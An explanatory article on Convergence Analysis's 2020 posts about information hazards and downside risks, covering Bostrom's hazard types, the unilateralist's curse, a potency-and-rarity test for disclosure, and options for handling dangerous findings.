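# Convergence Analysis's 2020 framework for downside risks and information hazards

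## The posts and the kinds of harm they describe

Convergence Analysis is a research group that works on strategy for reducing existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Between February and June 2020, it published five connected posts about how people trying to make the world safer can make it more dangerous. For example, a biologist who studies how a pathogen spreads may reveal something useful to an attacker. A campaigner may get a sound idea into the newspapers in such a crude form that it puts off people who would have acted on it. The posts appeared on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two discussion sites where many readers choose careers and donations based on where they can do the most good.

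The group was tiny. Convergence Analysis traces its origin to a collaboration between David Kristoffersson and Justin Shovelain that ran from 2017 to 2021, before a relaunch as a ten-person think-tank on AI. In 2020 those two were its only full-time members. Michael Aird, who had previously published a psychology paper and taught at a high school, worked there part-time in the first half of the year. The five posts are:

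- *What are information hazards?* (5 February), a summary of an existing concept
- *Mapping downside risks and information hazards* (20 February), which sorts the effects an action can have
- *Information hazards: why you should care and what you can do* (23 February), with a quick test for dangerous information and a list of responses
- *Memetic downside risks: how ideas can evolve and cause harm* (25 February)
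- *Good and bad ways to think about downside risks* (11 June), which compares four attitudes to possible harm

Aird wrote most of the text and developed the ideas with Shovelain, and Kristoffersson commented. None of the four February posts lists all three as authors. In *What are information hazards?*, Aird writes in the first person and thanks the other two for feedback. The bibliographic entries for *Information hazards* (2020) and *Memetic downside risks* (2020) list Aird alone.

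Those last two posts rework material from an earlier piece, *Why Care About Meme Hazards and Thoughts on How to Handle Them*, in which Shovelain and Gómez Emilsson advised people to worry most about ideas that are both novel and capable of large effects. They also listed fourteen possible responses and eight ways in which ideas mutate. Aird reworked the advice and the list of responses into the post of 23 February, and the list of mutations into the post of 25 February. Aird also departed from the older list of responses, which permits sharing an idea "if you conclude that there is no risk". Replying to a reader of the first post, Aird held that information can carry a real risk of harm and still be worth sharing, because the benefits may be larger.

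That position relies on expected value, the sum of the values of an action's possible results, each weighted by its probability. A downside risk is the possibility that an action meant or expected to be good overall will have a negative effect. If that effect occurs, it is called a downside effect. A downside risk always lowers an action's expected value but doesn't necessarily make it negative.

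### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the best-known term in the set, "information hazard". Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines it as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. Bostrom leaves out false information because many of the ways it causes harm are obvious. The paper names more than thirty types of hazard, and Aird's summary concentrates on three.

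A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. The idea that a fission reaction could make a bomb may be all that a well-prepared team needs, and a successful test shows every rival that such a bomb is possible. An attention hazard can arise from drawing attention to facts that anyone could look up. Someone who wants to do harm has a huge number of possible methods to search through, and a prominent public debate about defending against viruses shortens the search by suggesting that viruses are promising.

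Attention hazards are especially awkward for people who work on existential risk, because pointing out the worst vulnerabilities is a large part of their job. Bostrom grants that thinking about a risk could do more harm than good, and offers only the hope ("one likes to believe") that such work helps on balance. His paper catalogues the ways information can cause harm, but he expressly declines to estimate how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge.

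Aird corrects two common misreadings, one of which is that an information hazard harms only the person who learns the information. Aird suggests the name "knowledge hazards" for cases that do work this way, such as a spoiler that ruins a film for the viewer who hears it. These are a small share of information hazards, and in the cases that matter most, such as weapons designs and pathogens, most victims never see the information.

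An information hazard is a risk of harm, and the other misreading is to treat that harm as certain. People judge the risk in advance from what they know at the time, so a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can create a hazard even if the technology later proves safe. Using the term still requires some specific reason for concern. If there is only a general sense that something might go wrong, Aird prefers "potential information hazard", and warns against applying the label to all of biological research.

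### The map of effects

The post of 20 February classifies effects in two ways. An effect is positive or negative according to the analyst (whoever is using the map), and intended or unintended according to the actor's purpose. Because the analyst and the actor can be different people, the map can include deliberate harm, such as deaths that a terrorist intends and the analyst considers bad. Bostrom similarly treats hazards as dependent on point of view. For example, information that leads the police to a criminal is a hazard to the criminal, but not to anyone who wants the arrest.

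Aird's worked example is a computer science student who considers becoming an AI safety researcher, someone who tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophe.

| | The analyst judges the effect good | The analyst judges the effect bad |
|---|---|---|
| **The actor intends it** | Progress towards safe artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks); a good salary, part of which goes to work on other risks | Nothing, since the student aims at no harm |
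| **The actor does not intend it** | Interesting conversations with interesting people; by-products of general AI progress, such as better medical diagnosis | Insights that speed up AI in general, and with it the arrival of unsafe systems |

Downside effects are in the bottom right cell. Harms from information can be in either cell on the right, because people sometimes spread true information to hurt others. Neither category contains the other. A new charity that draws money away from a better one has a downside effect without involving dangerous information, while a weapons laboratory that works out a bomb design for its own army may deliberately do harm through information. The two categories overlap when a scientist publishes a pathogen's genome for good reasons and an attacker uses it. The student's risk is also in this overlap.

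In their earlier post, Shovelain and Gómez Emilsson gave a way to judge how much the bottom right cell should worry the student. Suppose an aligned AI, one whose goals fit what people want, is 100 times harder to build than an unaligned one. Then safety research makes matters worse, in relative terms, if it contributes more than one hundredth as much to unaligned AI as to aligned AI. For example, suppose the aligned system needs 1,000 units of work and the unaligned one needs 10. A project that adds 50 units to the first and 1 unit to the second completes 5% of the work on the aligned system and 10% of the work on the unaligned one.

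The factor of 100 is only an illustration, and the arithmetic treats the two systems as separate races. If developers can add safety methods to whichever system arrives first, the comparison looks much better for the student. Aird concludes only that the hazard could be large enough to make the career a mistake, and that thinking about it early should at least help the student pick a safer version of the work and watch for signs of trouble.

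The map has limits, some of which Aird points out. It has no scale, so a trivial harm can appear beside a catastrophe, and it has no place for roughly neutral effects. Its cells are equal in size even though Aird suspects that unintended harm is much more common than intended harm. "Unintended" also covers more than accidents. Aird's example is an official who introduces mass surveillance to reduce existential risk, knowing that it could lead to totalitarianism but not wanting that outcome. This seems to merge two different problems in one cell, because better foresight would help with harms that nobody expected but not with those that someone foresaw and accepted.

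### How ideas change as people pass them on

In its post of 25 February, Convergence Analysis defines memetic downside risks as risks of unintended harm from the way ideas evolve as they pass from person to person. It borrows the mechanism from biology. People repeat an idea (replication), they repeat it inexactly (mutation), and some versions catch on better than others (selection). Information hazards differ in that they concern what somebody could do with true information.

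"Idea" here covers true and false claims, moral views, plans and methods, and each phrasing of an idea counts as a separate variant. The category therefore only partly overlaps with information hazards. Claims for alternative medicine may spread because they are simpler and more impressive than those of mainstream medicine, and they can hurt people, but the false ones are not information hazards. Conversely, giving a pathogen's sequence to one person who will misuse it is an information hazard even if that person never shares it.

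The post's main example is 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that popularised "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate more to effective organisations. It always regarded this as one strategy among many, and thought that only a minority of people should follow it. The press and the public picked up the idea without these caveats. 80,000 Hours later reported that people had come to see it "primarily as the people who advocate for earning to give", and that this had put off some who would otherwise have taken an interest. This could happen without anyone lying, because the distorted version grabbed more attention and was easier to remember.

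The post names four directions in which selection tends to push:

- Simplicity. A simple version is easier to understand, remember and repeat, as with earning to give.
- Salience, meaning how much an idea stands out. An AI researcher gives a careful talk about existential risk, several newspapers cover it, and the article that travels furthest has a picture of the Terminator and a headline about extinction within 20 years. Serious work on the subject then loses respect.
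- Usefulness. This is mostly a good thing, since better methods displace worse ones. But the same process has refined the research methods behind dangerous technologies, and an idea can also be useful to its holder merely as a badge of loyalty to a political camp, which may feed polarisation.
- Perceived usefulness. "This treatment cures cancer" looks more valuable than the same finding with its unrepresentative sample and uncontrolled variables attached, and money may follow the wrong cure.

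The earlier list by Shovelain and Gómez Emilsson is still recognisable in the later one. Ease of memorising is now part of simplicity, social signalling is part of usefulness, and overselling is part of perceived usefulness. Arms races, in which one side's competitive edge forces its rivals to copy and improve on it, no longer have a separate entry.

Ideas can also change in two ways without selection. Copying introduces random errors, as in the children's game of telephone, and chance affects which existing ideas survive. The post calls the second process memetic drift, by analogy with genetic drift. According to the post, both should usually do harm, because there are more ways for a random change to spoil a good idea than to improve it, though each change may be small.

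The post's advice draws on two existing proposals. The Centre for Effective Altruism, an organisation that supports the movement, responded to episodes like earning to give with a "fidelity model" of communication. It became warier of channels that distort ideas, such as mass media and heated arguments on Twitter, and put more weight on academic publications and local, in-person conversations. Stefan Schubert's recommendations address "hedge drift", the tendency of caveats to fall away as a claim spreads. If the post is right about selection, a caveat several paragraphs away from its claim will be among the first things lost, so an author who needs it to survive should include it in the sentence that people will quote. The post also acknowledges that some people are already too cautious about what they share, and that practical obstacles, such as the difficulty of getting into academic journals,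 can justify a cruder channel.

Convergence Analysis calls many of these claims somewhat speculative and asks for evidence on how often ideas move in each direction and how often that does harm. Some evidence already existed in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaid, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015), in which participants passed information about triclosan, a widely used antibacterial agent, from person to person along chains of ten. The messages became shorter and gradually less accurate, and people at the end of different chains received quite different accounts. The chains preserved the sense of how risky triclosan was better than they preserved the facts. Participants changed the message to fit what they already believed, which influenced the next person's judgement. In computer simulations built on that mechanism, small initial biases grew more extreme along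 the chain, even when the original message contradicted them.

The shortening fits the claim about simplicity, and the divergence between chains fits the claim about noise. But the audience's prior opinion had the strongest effect in the experiment, and it is not among the post's four directions (the remark about political loyalty comes closest). Each participant also received only one message and had to pass something on, so the experiment tested mutation but not the other half of the theory, competition between rival versions. Competition in the press caused the damage to 80,000 Hours.

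Newer experiments have had more mixed results. *From Storytelling to Facebook* (2022) reports a test with 1,080 British participants in chains of three. Negative, disgusting and threatening content each had 120 chains, half with the striking detail and half with a neutral replacement. Negative and threatening details survived retelling better than neutral ones. Disgusting details did not, so attention-grabbing content does not always have an advantage. In *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, Popovic and colleagues (2020) studied a single step of such a chain. They gave 146 people six articles with differing views of the chemical triclosan, three minutes for each, and then 17 minutes to write a message about it to another participant. Concern about triclosan rose less among people under stress, contrary to what the idea that fear drives exaggeration would suggest.

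In chain experiments on topics such as nuclear power and food additives, showing people the original balanced information again did not reduce the bias, but knowledge of the subject did. Publishing a correction may therefore achieve little, which is a reason for a worried author to get the first version right and give it to people who know the field. In *Risk Perception*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release on the triclosan chains, the researchers instead call for open and transparent communication of the scientific evidence, without scaremongering or false reassurance. None of these experiments compared open communication with sharing among a narrow group, so they don't show which advice is better.

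### Policy work, field-building and mass communication

Aird later wrote a quick list for research fellows at the Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative, *Types of downside risks of longtermism-relevant policy, field-building, and comms work*. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. The list includes attention hazards and misleading framings that stick, both of which the 2020 posts had covered. The other entries would all fall in the map's cell for unintended harm, but they describe harm that happens through institutions and reputations, which the posts had barely discussed.

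A successful campaign can lock in a bad policy. A campaign can also turn a policy, an idea or a community into a partisan cause. A clumsy first approach to officials can make them less receptive to anyone who later raises similar concerns. Field-building can advance a risky area of research without revealing anything dangerous, by offering better training or making the area look exciting. Publicity can bring in many new people, some of them reckless or selfish, and the original small group can lose its outsized influence.

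Aird expected more of this work to be worth doing over time and did not mean the list as an argument against it. Aird also quotes Asya Bergal, whose own overlapping list included a harm missing from Aird's: a project can take up the available space, so that anyone who later wants to approach policymakers about the long-term future has to go through it.

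## How much weight possible harm should get

The map of effects can list an action's possible harms, but it has no scale for measuring them, so it doesn't settle whether to take the action. In *Good and bad ways to think about downside risks*, Aird (2020) describes four attitudes that Convergence Analysis had seen people take to that decision, usually without stating them, and argues for one.

The post's running example is a journalist who asks for an interview about AI safety. The interview could bring money, attention and talented people to the field. It could also make powerful actors more interested in AI, which would be an attention hazard. Or its ideas could reach the public in a crude, science-fiction form, which would be a memetic downside risk.

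### Four answers to the journalist

Someone with the unconcerned attitude accepts the interview without considering possible harm. The best argument for this attitude is that people who worried before every good deed would do very few, and the world would be worse off. Aird partly accepts this argument but thinks there is plenty of room between carelessness and paralysis. An enthusiastic person also loses little by checking for harm, because checking spoils the excitement only when the interview would have done harm, and the excitement was supposed to be about doing good.

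Someone with the harm-avoidance attitude declines to act whenever there is any downside risk, even if they and their trusted advisers think, after careful thought, that the benefits are larger. The attitude draws on a strong intuition that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Aird answers that the world is so connected that every action harms someone, and so does doing nothing. If a researcher declines an interview about AI safety, the journalist may interview someone less qualified, or AI safety may stay neglected.

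A researcher with the compliance attitude checks the risks and declines if they are too high, but sees the check as a duty that gets in the way of the real aim. Aird has little against this in principle, since it can lead to exactly the right decisions, but worries that people who find caution a burden will apply it too rarely and too lightly. That is plausible, but Aird offers no evidence for it, and a sense of duty might hold up better than private judgement when an opportunity is exciting.

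The pure expected value attitude, which Aird recommends, treats avoiding harm as the same kind of achievement as producing a benefit. The researcher compares the likely effects of the interview with what would happen otherwise, and accepts if the balance is good. A safer version, such as giving written answers and showing them to trusted people first, may be better still. If the balance is bad and no change can fix it, declining is a success, and explaining the reasons to others might do further good.

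Aird would give no thought to the risks of routine actions, such as most conversations, and would quickly check most other actions. He would think longer about major actions and any others where the quick check reveals a possible risk. For the interview, half an hour of weighing the possible effects, without numbers, might be enough. A detailed assessment with input from other people makes sense when the extra information is likely to be valuable.

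Aird assumes an "approximately consequentialist" ethics, in which the rightness of an action depends roughly on how good its consequences are. The post addresses readers who already accept this ethics but feel drawn to one of the other attitudes, so it mostly argues that harm-avoidance conflicts with their own views. It does not discuss whether they should accept this ethics.

### The philosophical case for avoiding harm

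Many moral philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. In a thought experiment by Bernard Williams, an officer is about to have twenty captives shot, but offers to free nineteen if a visitor named Jim shoots the other one. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) note in *On the desire to make a difference* that most authors think Jim should shoot, all things considered, but that non-consequentialists generally see very strong reasons against it. On this view, the harm a person does gets extra weight but is not absolutely forbidden.

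Aird's argument about paralysis works against a ban on all risk of harm, but it doesn't rule out giving extra weight to the harms one causes. Suppose the interview has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm. Its expected value is +2, so Aird would accept. Someone who counts their own harms double gets −2 and declines, but would still accept many interviews with better odds. Aird gives no answer to this person beyond the post's starting assumption. Still, the distinction between doing and allowing harm seems strongest for direct injury to particular people, and the interview's harms are diffuse and depend on other people's choices.

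Another defence of avoiding harm appeals to risk aversion. Just as a cautious investor prefers a certain $100 to even odds of $50 and $150, a cautious altruist might prefer a modest, reliable contribution to a gamble that could achieve nothing or backfire. Greaves and colleagues argue that this comparison misleads people who want the world to be better. In their example, a coin toss affects how good the world will be, and someone can do nothing or choose one of two options. The version here sets a small bonus in that example at 2.

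| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 22 |

Suppose the world's goodness will be 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, before anyone acts. Option A adds 10 either way, while option B adds nothing on heads and 22 on tails. Someone who wants to avoid risk in their own contribution may choose A. But A gives the world even odds of ending at 10 or 20, while B gives it even odds of ending at 10 or 22. B is at least as likely as A to reach any given level of goodness, and more likely to exceed 20. Decision theorists call this stochastic dominance, and someone who cares only about how the world goes should choose B.

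The same reasoning applies to the risk of doing harm. Suppose another option leaves the world at 0 on heads and 11 on tails. Compared with doing nothing, it does 10 units of harm on heads and 11 units of good on tails, so a harm-averse person would refuse it. Yet it gives the world even odds of 0 and 11, which is better than the even odds of 0 and 10 from doing nothing.

Groups of cautious altruists can do worse still. In another of the paper's examples, two people each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives for certain but does slight harm, and a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. The risky projects are linked so that if both people try them, exactly one succeeds. If both people choose the safe project to avoid the risk of achieving nothing, they save four lives in total and do the slight harm twice. If both had taken the risk, they would have saved four lives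 for certain and done no harm.

Greaves and colleagues don't assume consequentialism, and conclude only that these preferences can't express pure benevolence. They suspect that many people with such preferences want their own lives to be meaningful. So the argument is strong against someone who avoids risky projects in order to do the most good, but it doesn't count against Jim's reluctance to shoot. It is also compatible with aversion to risk in the state of the world as a whole, a departure from pure expected value that Aird mentions only in a footnote.

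### When any one person can act alone

A commenter on Aird's post warned that a naive use of expected value could lead to the unilateralist's curse. Aird called leaving out the curse an important oversight and added two mentions of it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of well-meaning people, any one of whom can take a step that affects everyone. If the step is harmful, the person most likely to take it is whoever most overestimates its value. Similarly, the winner of an auction may have paid too much, because everyone else valued the item less (Armstrong, 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*).

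One of their historical cases is Thomas Austin, a grazier who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same but had not, and the rabbits went on to ruin large areas of farmland. The EA Wiki, a reference site for the effective altruism movement, lists an article on the laboratory synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, as another possible case.

In the model, each of *n* people independently estimates the step's value, and each estimate equals the true value plus a random error. If the step is harmful and each person has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it good, the probability that at least one of them takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose the journalist calls one researcher after another until somebody agrees, the interview would do harm, and each researcher has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it good. The probability of the interview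 taking place is then 1 − 0.9^*n*, which is 41% for five researchers and 65% for ten, even though none of them is selfish, reckless or biased towards acting.

Aird's advice to consider what would happen otherwise can make this worse. If each researcher expects somebody less qualified to accept, each has a reason to accept first, and the interview may go ahead even though all of them would prefer that it did not. (The formal model leaves this out by assuming that the step has the same value whoever takes it.)

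Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity". People who act for the common good in such situations should lower their chance of acting alone to a level that would remove the curse if everyone did the same. The principle also covers the reverse case, in which any one person can block a good project, as with a veto. They describe three ways to follow it:

- People can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This may not end the disagreement, and it can be dangerous if the evidence is itself an information hazard.
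- Each person can correct their own estimate by asking what the step is probably worth if everyone else has judged it harmful.
- Each person can keep their own opinion but leave the decision to a law, a vote or an agreed decision-maker. The slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought".

Leaving the decision to others can greatly reduce the chance of harm. The paper uses an arbitrary rule as an illustration. If only the tallest of the five researchers may decide, the chance of the harmful interview falls from 41% to 10%. A majority vote brings it below 1%, because at least three of the five would have to make the same mistake independently. When people can't communicate, each can imagine the vote and follow the likely result. But it isn't obvious who should vote. A vote among those able to take the step leaves out people who never acquired the ability because they thought the step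 was a bad idea.

Aird replies to the objection by keeping expected value and adjusting for the curse. This can work in the same model. Suppose a step is worth −1 and people's errors have a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16% chance of judging the step good, and there is about a 50% chance that at least one of four people takes it. If the true values of possible steps have a mean of zero and the same standard deviation, the best rule for four people is for each to act only when their own estimate exceeds 1. This reduces the chance of the harmful step to about 9%, while a step that is truly worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* makes the related point that this flaw in collective action doesn't affect every kind of agent.

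But the calculation requires each person to know roughly how many others could act, how large everyone's errors are, and that the others are using the same rule. Bostrom and colleagues think people typically won't be able to do it. Caution by one person also achieves little. If one of the four holds back entirely and the others carry on as before, the chance of the harmful step only falls from 50% to 40%. Aird's reply is correct in theory, but "adjusting where necessary" gives a reader no idea how much to adjust, and a shared rule will often be more reliable. The case for the compliance attitude is therefore stronger than Aird allows, since a rule against acting alone matters most when a person's own estimate favors going ahead.

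The main argument against such rules comes from history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that conformity would have made the past better, a concession that *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* quotes against them. They respond that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures, and that earlier societies were perhaps so deferential that the curse happened to correct for it. They also suggest that the imagined vote could include outsiders, who might have supported Ellsberg. This makes the principle rather easy to stretch, because a would-be leaker can usually think of some group that would approve.

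### Choosing among one's own options

Another commenter argued that people should lean towards minimising harm, because they consider only the options they overrate. For example, nine possible actions might each truly be worth −1, while a person estimates their values as −5, −4, −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. These estimates average −1, so the person is not optimistic in general. But the person seriously considers only the three actions that look good, whose estimates average 2, and any of the three would do harm.

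Aird found it plausible that people overrate their plans, and recognised this as the logic of the unilateralist's curse applied to one person with many options. He added that other biases, such as a preference for the status quo, make people too cautious, and that only empirical work could show which tendency is stronger in a given field. If people do overrate their plans, they can correct their estimates and still use expected value to decide.

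The point about opposing biases doesn't really answer the objection, since the nine estimates contain no bias. Random error is enough to cause the problem if people pick whatever looks best. The suggestion to correct the estimates is a better answer. Suppose actions of some type vary around a true average of −1, and a person's errors are as large as that variation. The best guess for any action is then halfway between −1 and the person's own estimate. An action that looks worth 3 is probably worth about 1, and one that looks worth less than 1 is probably harmful. In practice, this correction means requiring a margin of safety, which is close to what the commenter wanted. The hard part is knowing the average for a type of action such as media interviews about AI, and nobody in the exchange offered one. Aird did accept that, if such a bias exists, it could be unwise to promote the expected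 value attitude without warning people about the bias.

### How large the harms can be

How wide the margin should be depends partly on how bad the worst results are. Effective altruists often argue that the best projects do many times more good than the average one. Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020), in *Counterproductive Altruism*, reply that the usual arguments for this also suggest a "heavy left tail", meaning that the worst projects do many times more harm than ordinary failures.

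One of their arguments is that anyone who takes on a hugely valuable goal has some chance of crowding out a more competent person who would have reached it. The loss would then be as large as the success would have been. Any project with enormous promise could therefore do enormous harm, though the argument doesn't establish how often this happens.

They conclude that people should judge a type of project by its worst cases as well as its best, since a type can do harm overall even if almost every example does good. For example, if 99 projects each do 1 unit of good and the hundredth does 200 units of harm, the net result is 101 units of harm. Someone doing the kind of quick check Aird recommends could easily miss this if they consider only what usually happens. On the other hand, stopping someone else's disastrous project may be among the most valuable things an altruist can do.

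Heavy tails also remove a reassuring feature of the unilateralist's curse, which is that people rarely take very harmful steps by mistake. If errors in judging a step's value have a standard deviation of 1, the chance that at least one of five people takes a step worth −1 is 58%, but for a step worth −3 it is less than 1%. The lower figure assumes that people judge disasters as accurately as minor mistakes. Kokotajlo and Oprea argue that, without specific research, uncertainty about a project's effects covers many orders of magnitude. If errors are three times as large for the step worth −3, the chance that at least one of the five takes it rises to 58%.

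## When to hold information back

Nobody can estimate the good and harm of everything they write or say, so in Convergence Analysis's post of 23 February 2020, Aird and Shovelain offer a quick way to pick out the information worth assessing.

Aird and Shovelain give two reasons why the harm from disclosing information could be very large. First, an existential catastrophe is more likely to come from human activity than from nature, and perhaps most likely to come from new technology, which people build by developing and sharing information. Second, disclosure is very hard to undo, because people may forget a fact or lose interest in it, but nobody can "un-share" it. They conclude that one disclosure could, in some situations, do more expected harm than all the good a person does in the rest of their life. They think hazards that are very large but less extreme than this are much more common,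 though they don't estimate how often either kind occurs.

Few people will ever make a discovery that dangerous, but many more could do harm by passing on someone else's. For example, a person might read about a technology in an academic journal and warn national security officials, who would otherwise never have seen the article and who then decide to turn the technology into a weapon. Malicious people may also lack intelligence or imagination, so an ordinary researcher can easily think of something they have missed. The post is for people who research or often think about advanced technologies or catastrophic risks.

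### The test

A researcher who may develop or share some information works through three questions:

1. Does it relate to advanced technology or catastrophic risk? If not, there is no need to worry.
2. Is it potent? Potency depends on how many people the information could affect, how strongly and for how long. If potency is low, the researcher can go ahead.
3. Is it counterfactually rare? Rarity is high if few other people have the information, or something similar, and few would soon get it anyway. This depends on how much specialised knowledge the discovery takes, how counterintuitive it is, and what incentives others have to find and share it.

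The post gives what somebody had for breakfast as an example of information with low potency. The knowledge that nuclear weapons can be built is extremely potent but no longer rare, so hiding it would be pointless. In such cases Aird and Shovelain recommend implementation-related responses, which make known information harder to use for harm. For example, governments can control access to nuclear materials and promote norms against building the weapons. A new way to engineer a virus could be both potent and rare. Its discoverer should think further about the danger and consider information-related responses, which change whether or how people develop or spread the information. Researchers can also test for potency and rarity before starting a project, by asking what the results might reveal.

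The post's closing summary covers only three of the four combinations of potency and rarity. It leaves out information with low potency and high rarity, such as what an ordinary person ate for breakfast today. The test still covers that case, because when potency is low, rarity doesn't need to be considered.

The same questions apply to information that could do good. Information about the benefits of handwashing is potent but widely known, so providing clean water may achieve more than repeating the advice. Knowledge of a new cure for cancer would be potent and rare, so whoever discovers it should tell doctors and patients.

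Attention hazards fit the test less well. The technology in the journal article was already public, so a researcher could easily score it as common and stop worrying about disclosure. To get the answer that Aird and Shovelain seem to want, the researcher has to ask how rare the information is among the people who would hear it. A reading list on information hazards from Nonlinear, an incubator for projects on the long-term future, includes a similar warning that information can be familiar to a researcher, and available to anyone who looks, without being widely known. The list's example is the poisoning of Tylenol capsules, which was possible for a long time before publicity prompted a series of cases.

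The benchmark *SciHazard* (2026) shows one way to measure part of rarity. Its procedure breaks a response on a scientific subject into as many as ten technical claims and runs up to three web searches for each. A language model then grades how easily the searches turn up each claim and how many separate sources a person would have to combine to reconstruct it. The second grade is useful because a set of instructions can be rare even if every step is public. But a web search can't show whether another laboratory is about to make the same discovery, or whether anyone with bad intentions has thought to look.

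### What rarity changes

The rarer a piece of information is, the more difference one person's disclosure makes. As an illustration that is not from the post, suppose a finding does 10 units of harm and 8 units of good for each year earlier that people learn it. If another group would have published it in six months, publishing it now does 1 unit of net harm. If nobody else would have found it for ten years, publishing it does 20 units of net harm. If the finding instead did 8 units of harm and 10 of good each year, publishing it would do 1 unit of net good in the first case and 20 in the second.

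A finding's rarity affects how much is at stake in publishing it, but not whether publishing it is good or bad. If a finding is potent and rare, wrongly publishing or wrongly withholding it would have serious consequences, so it is worth spending half a day thinking the decision through. Potency and rarity are not, by themselves, reasons to keep a finding secret.

The example assumes every year is alike, which often isn't true. If a defence will be ready in a year, most of the harm may come from publishing before then, and a short delay could make a dangerous publication beneficial.

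### Attackers and defenders

Whether publishing information does more good than harm depends partly on who can use it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publishing research would help people who want to misuse it more than it would help people who want to prevent misuse.

Attackers gain little from publication if they would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe call this "counterfactual possession". Attackers also gain little if they don't read the research, can't understand it, or lack the money and skills to apply it. Publication therefore most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it.

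Who information helps most depends on what the researchers release. A deep scientific insight can help experts who couldn't quite have reached it themselves. Code is more useful to less skilled people, and a trained AI model is more useful to people who can't afford to train one.

For defenders, too, it matters whether they already have the knowledge and can apply it. But they also need people to work on a solution, and there has to be an effective one that they can put in place at a bearable cost. Software flaws usually meet these conditions, because a programmer can often write a fix within weeks and automatic updates deliver it.

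Physical locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and locksmiths called this irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building. Disclosure is worse still in nuclear engineering, because the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

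Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. People who misuse AI often exploit social habits, which nobody can patch. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone, which worked because people recognise each other by voice. The argument rests on a few examples and on comparisons with other fields, so it is better evidence against copying the norms of computer security than for any particular rate of harm. It also considers only security, and they say the general benefits of science could outweigh a loss of security.

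The paper's framework corrects a flaw in the rarity test, which measures how many people have the information but not who they are. Suppose thousands of hospital managers know about a weakness in the health system but no terrorist does. The information isn't rare, yet publishing it would mainly help attackers. Aird and Shovelain read the paper only after writing their post, and mention in a footnote that counterfactual possession is "somewhat similar" to rarity.

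A researcher who applies the rarity test gives less weight to a disclosure if someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe instead exclude this consideration and tell researchers to ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". Suppose five groups have the harmful finding from the earlier example, and nobody else would discover it for ten years. Each group expects another to publish within six months, so each estimates that publishing would do only 1 unit of harm. But if all five stay silent, they prevent 20 units of harm.

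Each approach seems right for a different decision. A journal or funder that can influence all five groups should use the field-wide question. A single group that is sure the others will publish can use Aird and Shovelain's test, which they designed for individuals, because the group's silence would prevent only 1 unit of harm. But being sure is a demanding condition. In a comment that Nonlinear quotes, Gregory Lewis argues that people should pre-empt someone else's harmful disclosure only in the rare cases where they know it is imminent, not merely possible.

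### Eleven responses

If information is both potent and rare, a researcher can choose among nine ways of handling it, which Convergence Analysis orders very roughly from mildest to most extreme. The researcher can combine several or switch from one to another later.

The mildest response is to develop or share the information anyway, because the benefits seem to justify the risks. The second is to finish the research but withhold the results, either permanently or until the risks are clearer. The third is to think more about the risks, before or while continuing the work. This order is slightly odd, since a researcher who stops to think has committed to less than one who finishes a dangerous project and must then keep it secret.

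Because disclosure is irreversible, waiting can be worth more than it first appears. Take a finding that nobody else would make for ten years, with a 60% chance of doing 2 units of net good a year and a 40% chance of doing 2 units of net harm. Publishing it now has an expected value of +4, so publishing looks better than permanent secrecy. But if another year of study would show whether the finding is beneficial or harmful, the researcher could wait and publish it only if it is beneficial, with nine years of benefit left. The expected value of waiting is then 0.6 × 18, or +10.8. If the researcher would learn nothing in that year, waiting only delays the decision.

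The next three responses limit what people learn, or who learns it:

- **Framing the information to reduce risk.** Someone with a new argument that certain technologies are dangerous could stress the need for caution and write in dry, academic language, without military imagery.
- **Sharing part of the information.** The same person could describe the risk of catastrophic accidents but leave out deliberate misuse, if the recommendations don't depend on it. They should check that readers can't reconstruct the missing part.
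- **Sharing it with some people.** A biology student who finds a weakness that terrorists could exploit in the health system could report it to the authorities without discussing it publicly.

Framing looks like the weakest of the three. If Convergence Analysis is right that ideas lose their caveats as they spread, people may repeat the alarming claim without the call for caution. Dry language may still help by making the idea less likely to spread.

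Someone who shares an idea with only some people must choose whom to tell. A reader's comment under the post quotes a procedure that Andrew Critch, an AI risk researcher, described in a podcast. He suggests that someone with a possibly dangerous idea tell three trusted people who reason well about extinction, worry about it with them for a few days, and then gradually tell more people, as a software company tests an update on a few users first. Critch would do this even for an idea with a 1% chance of posing an extinction threat. If 100 people each have such an idea and the risks are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one idea is a real threat.

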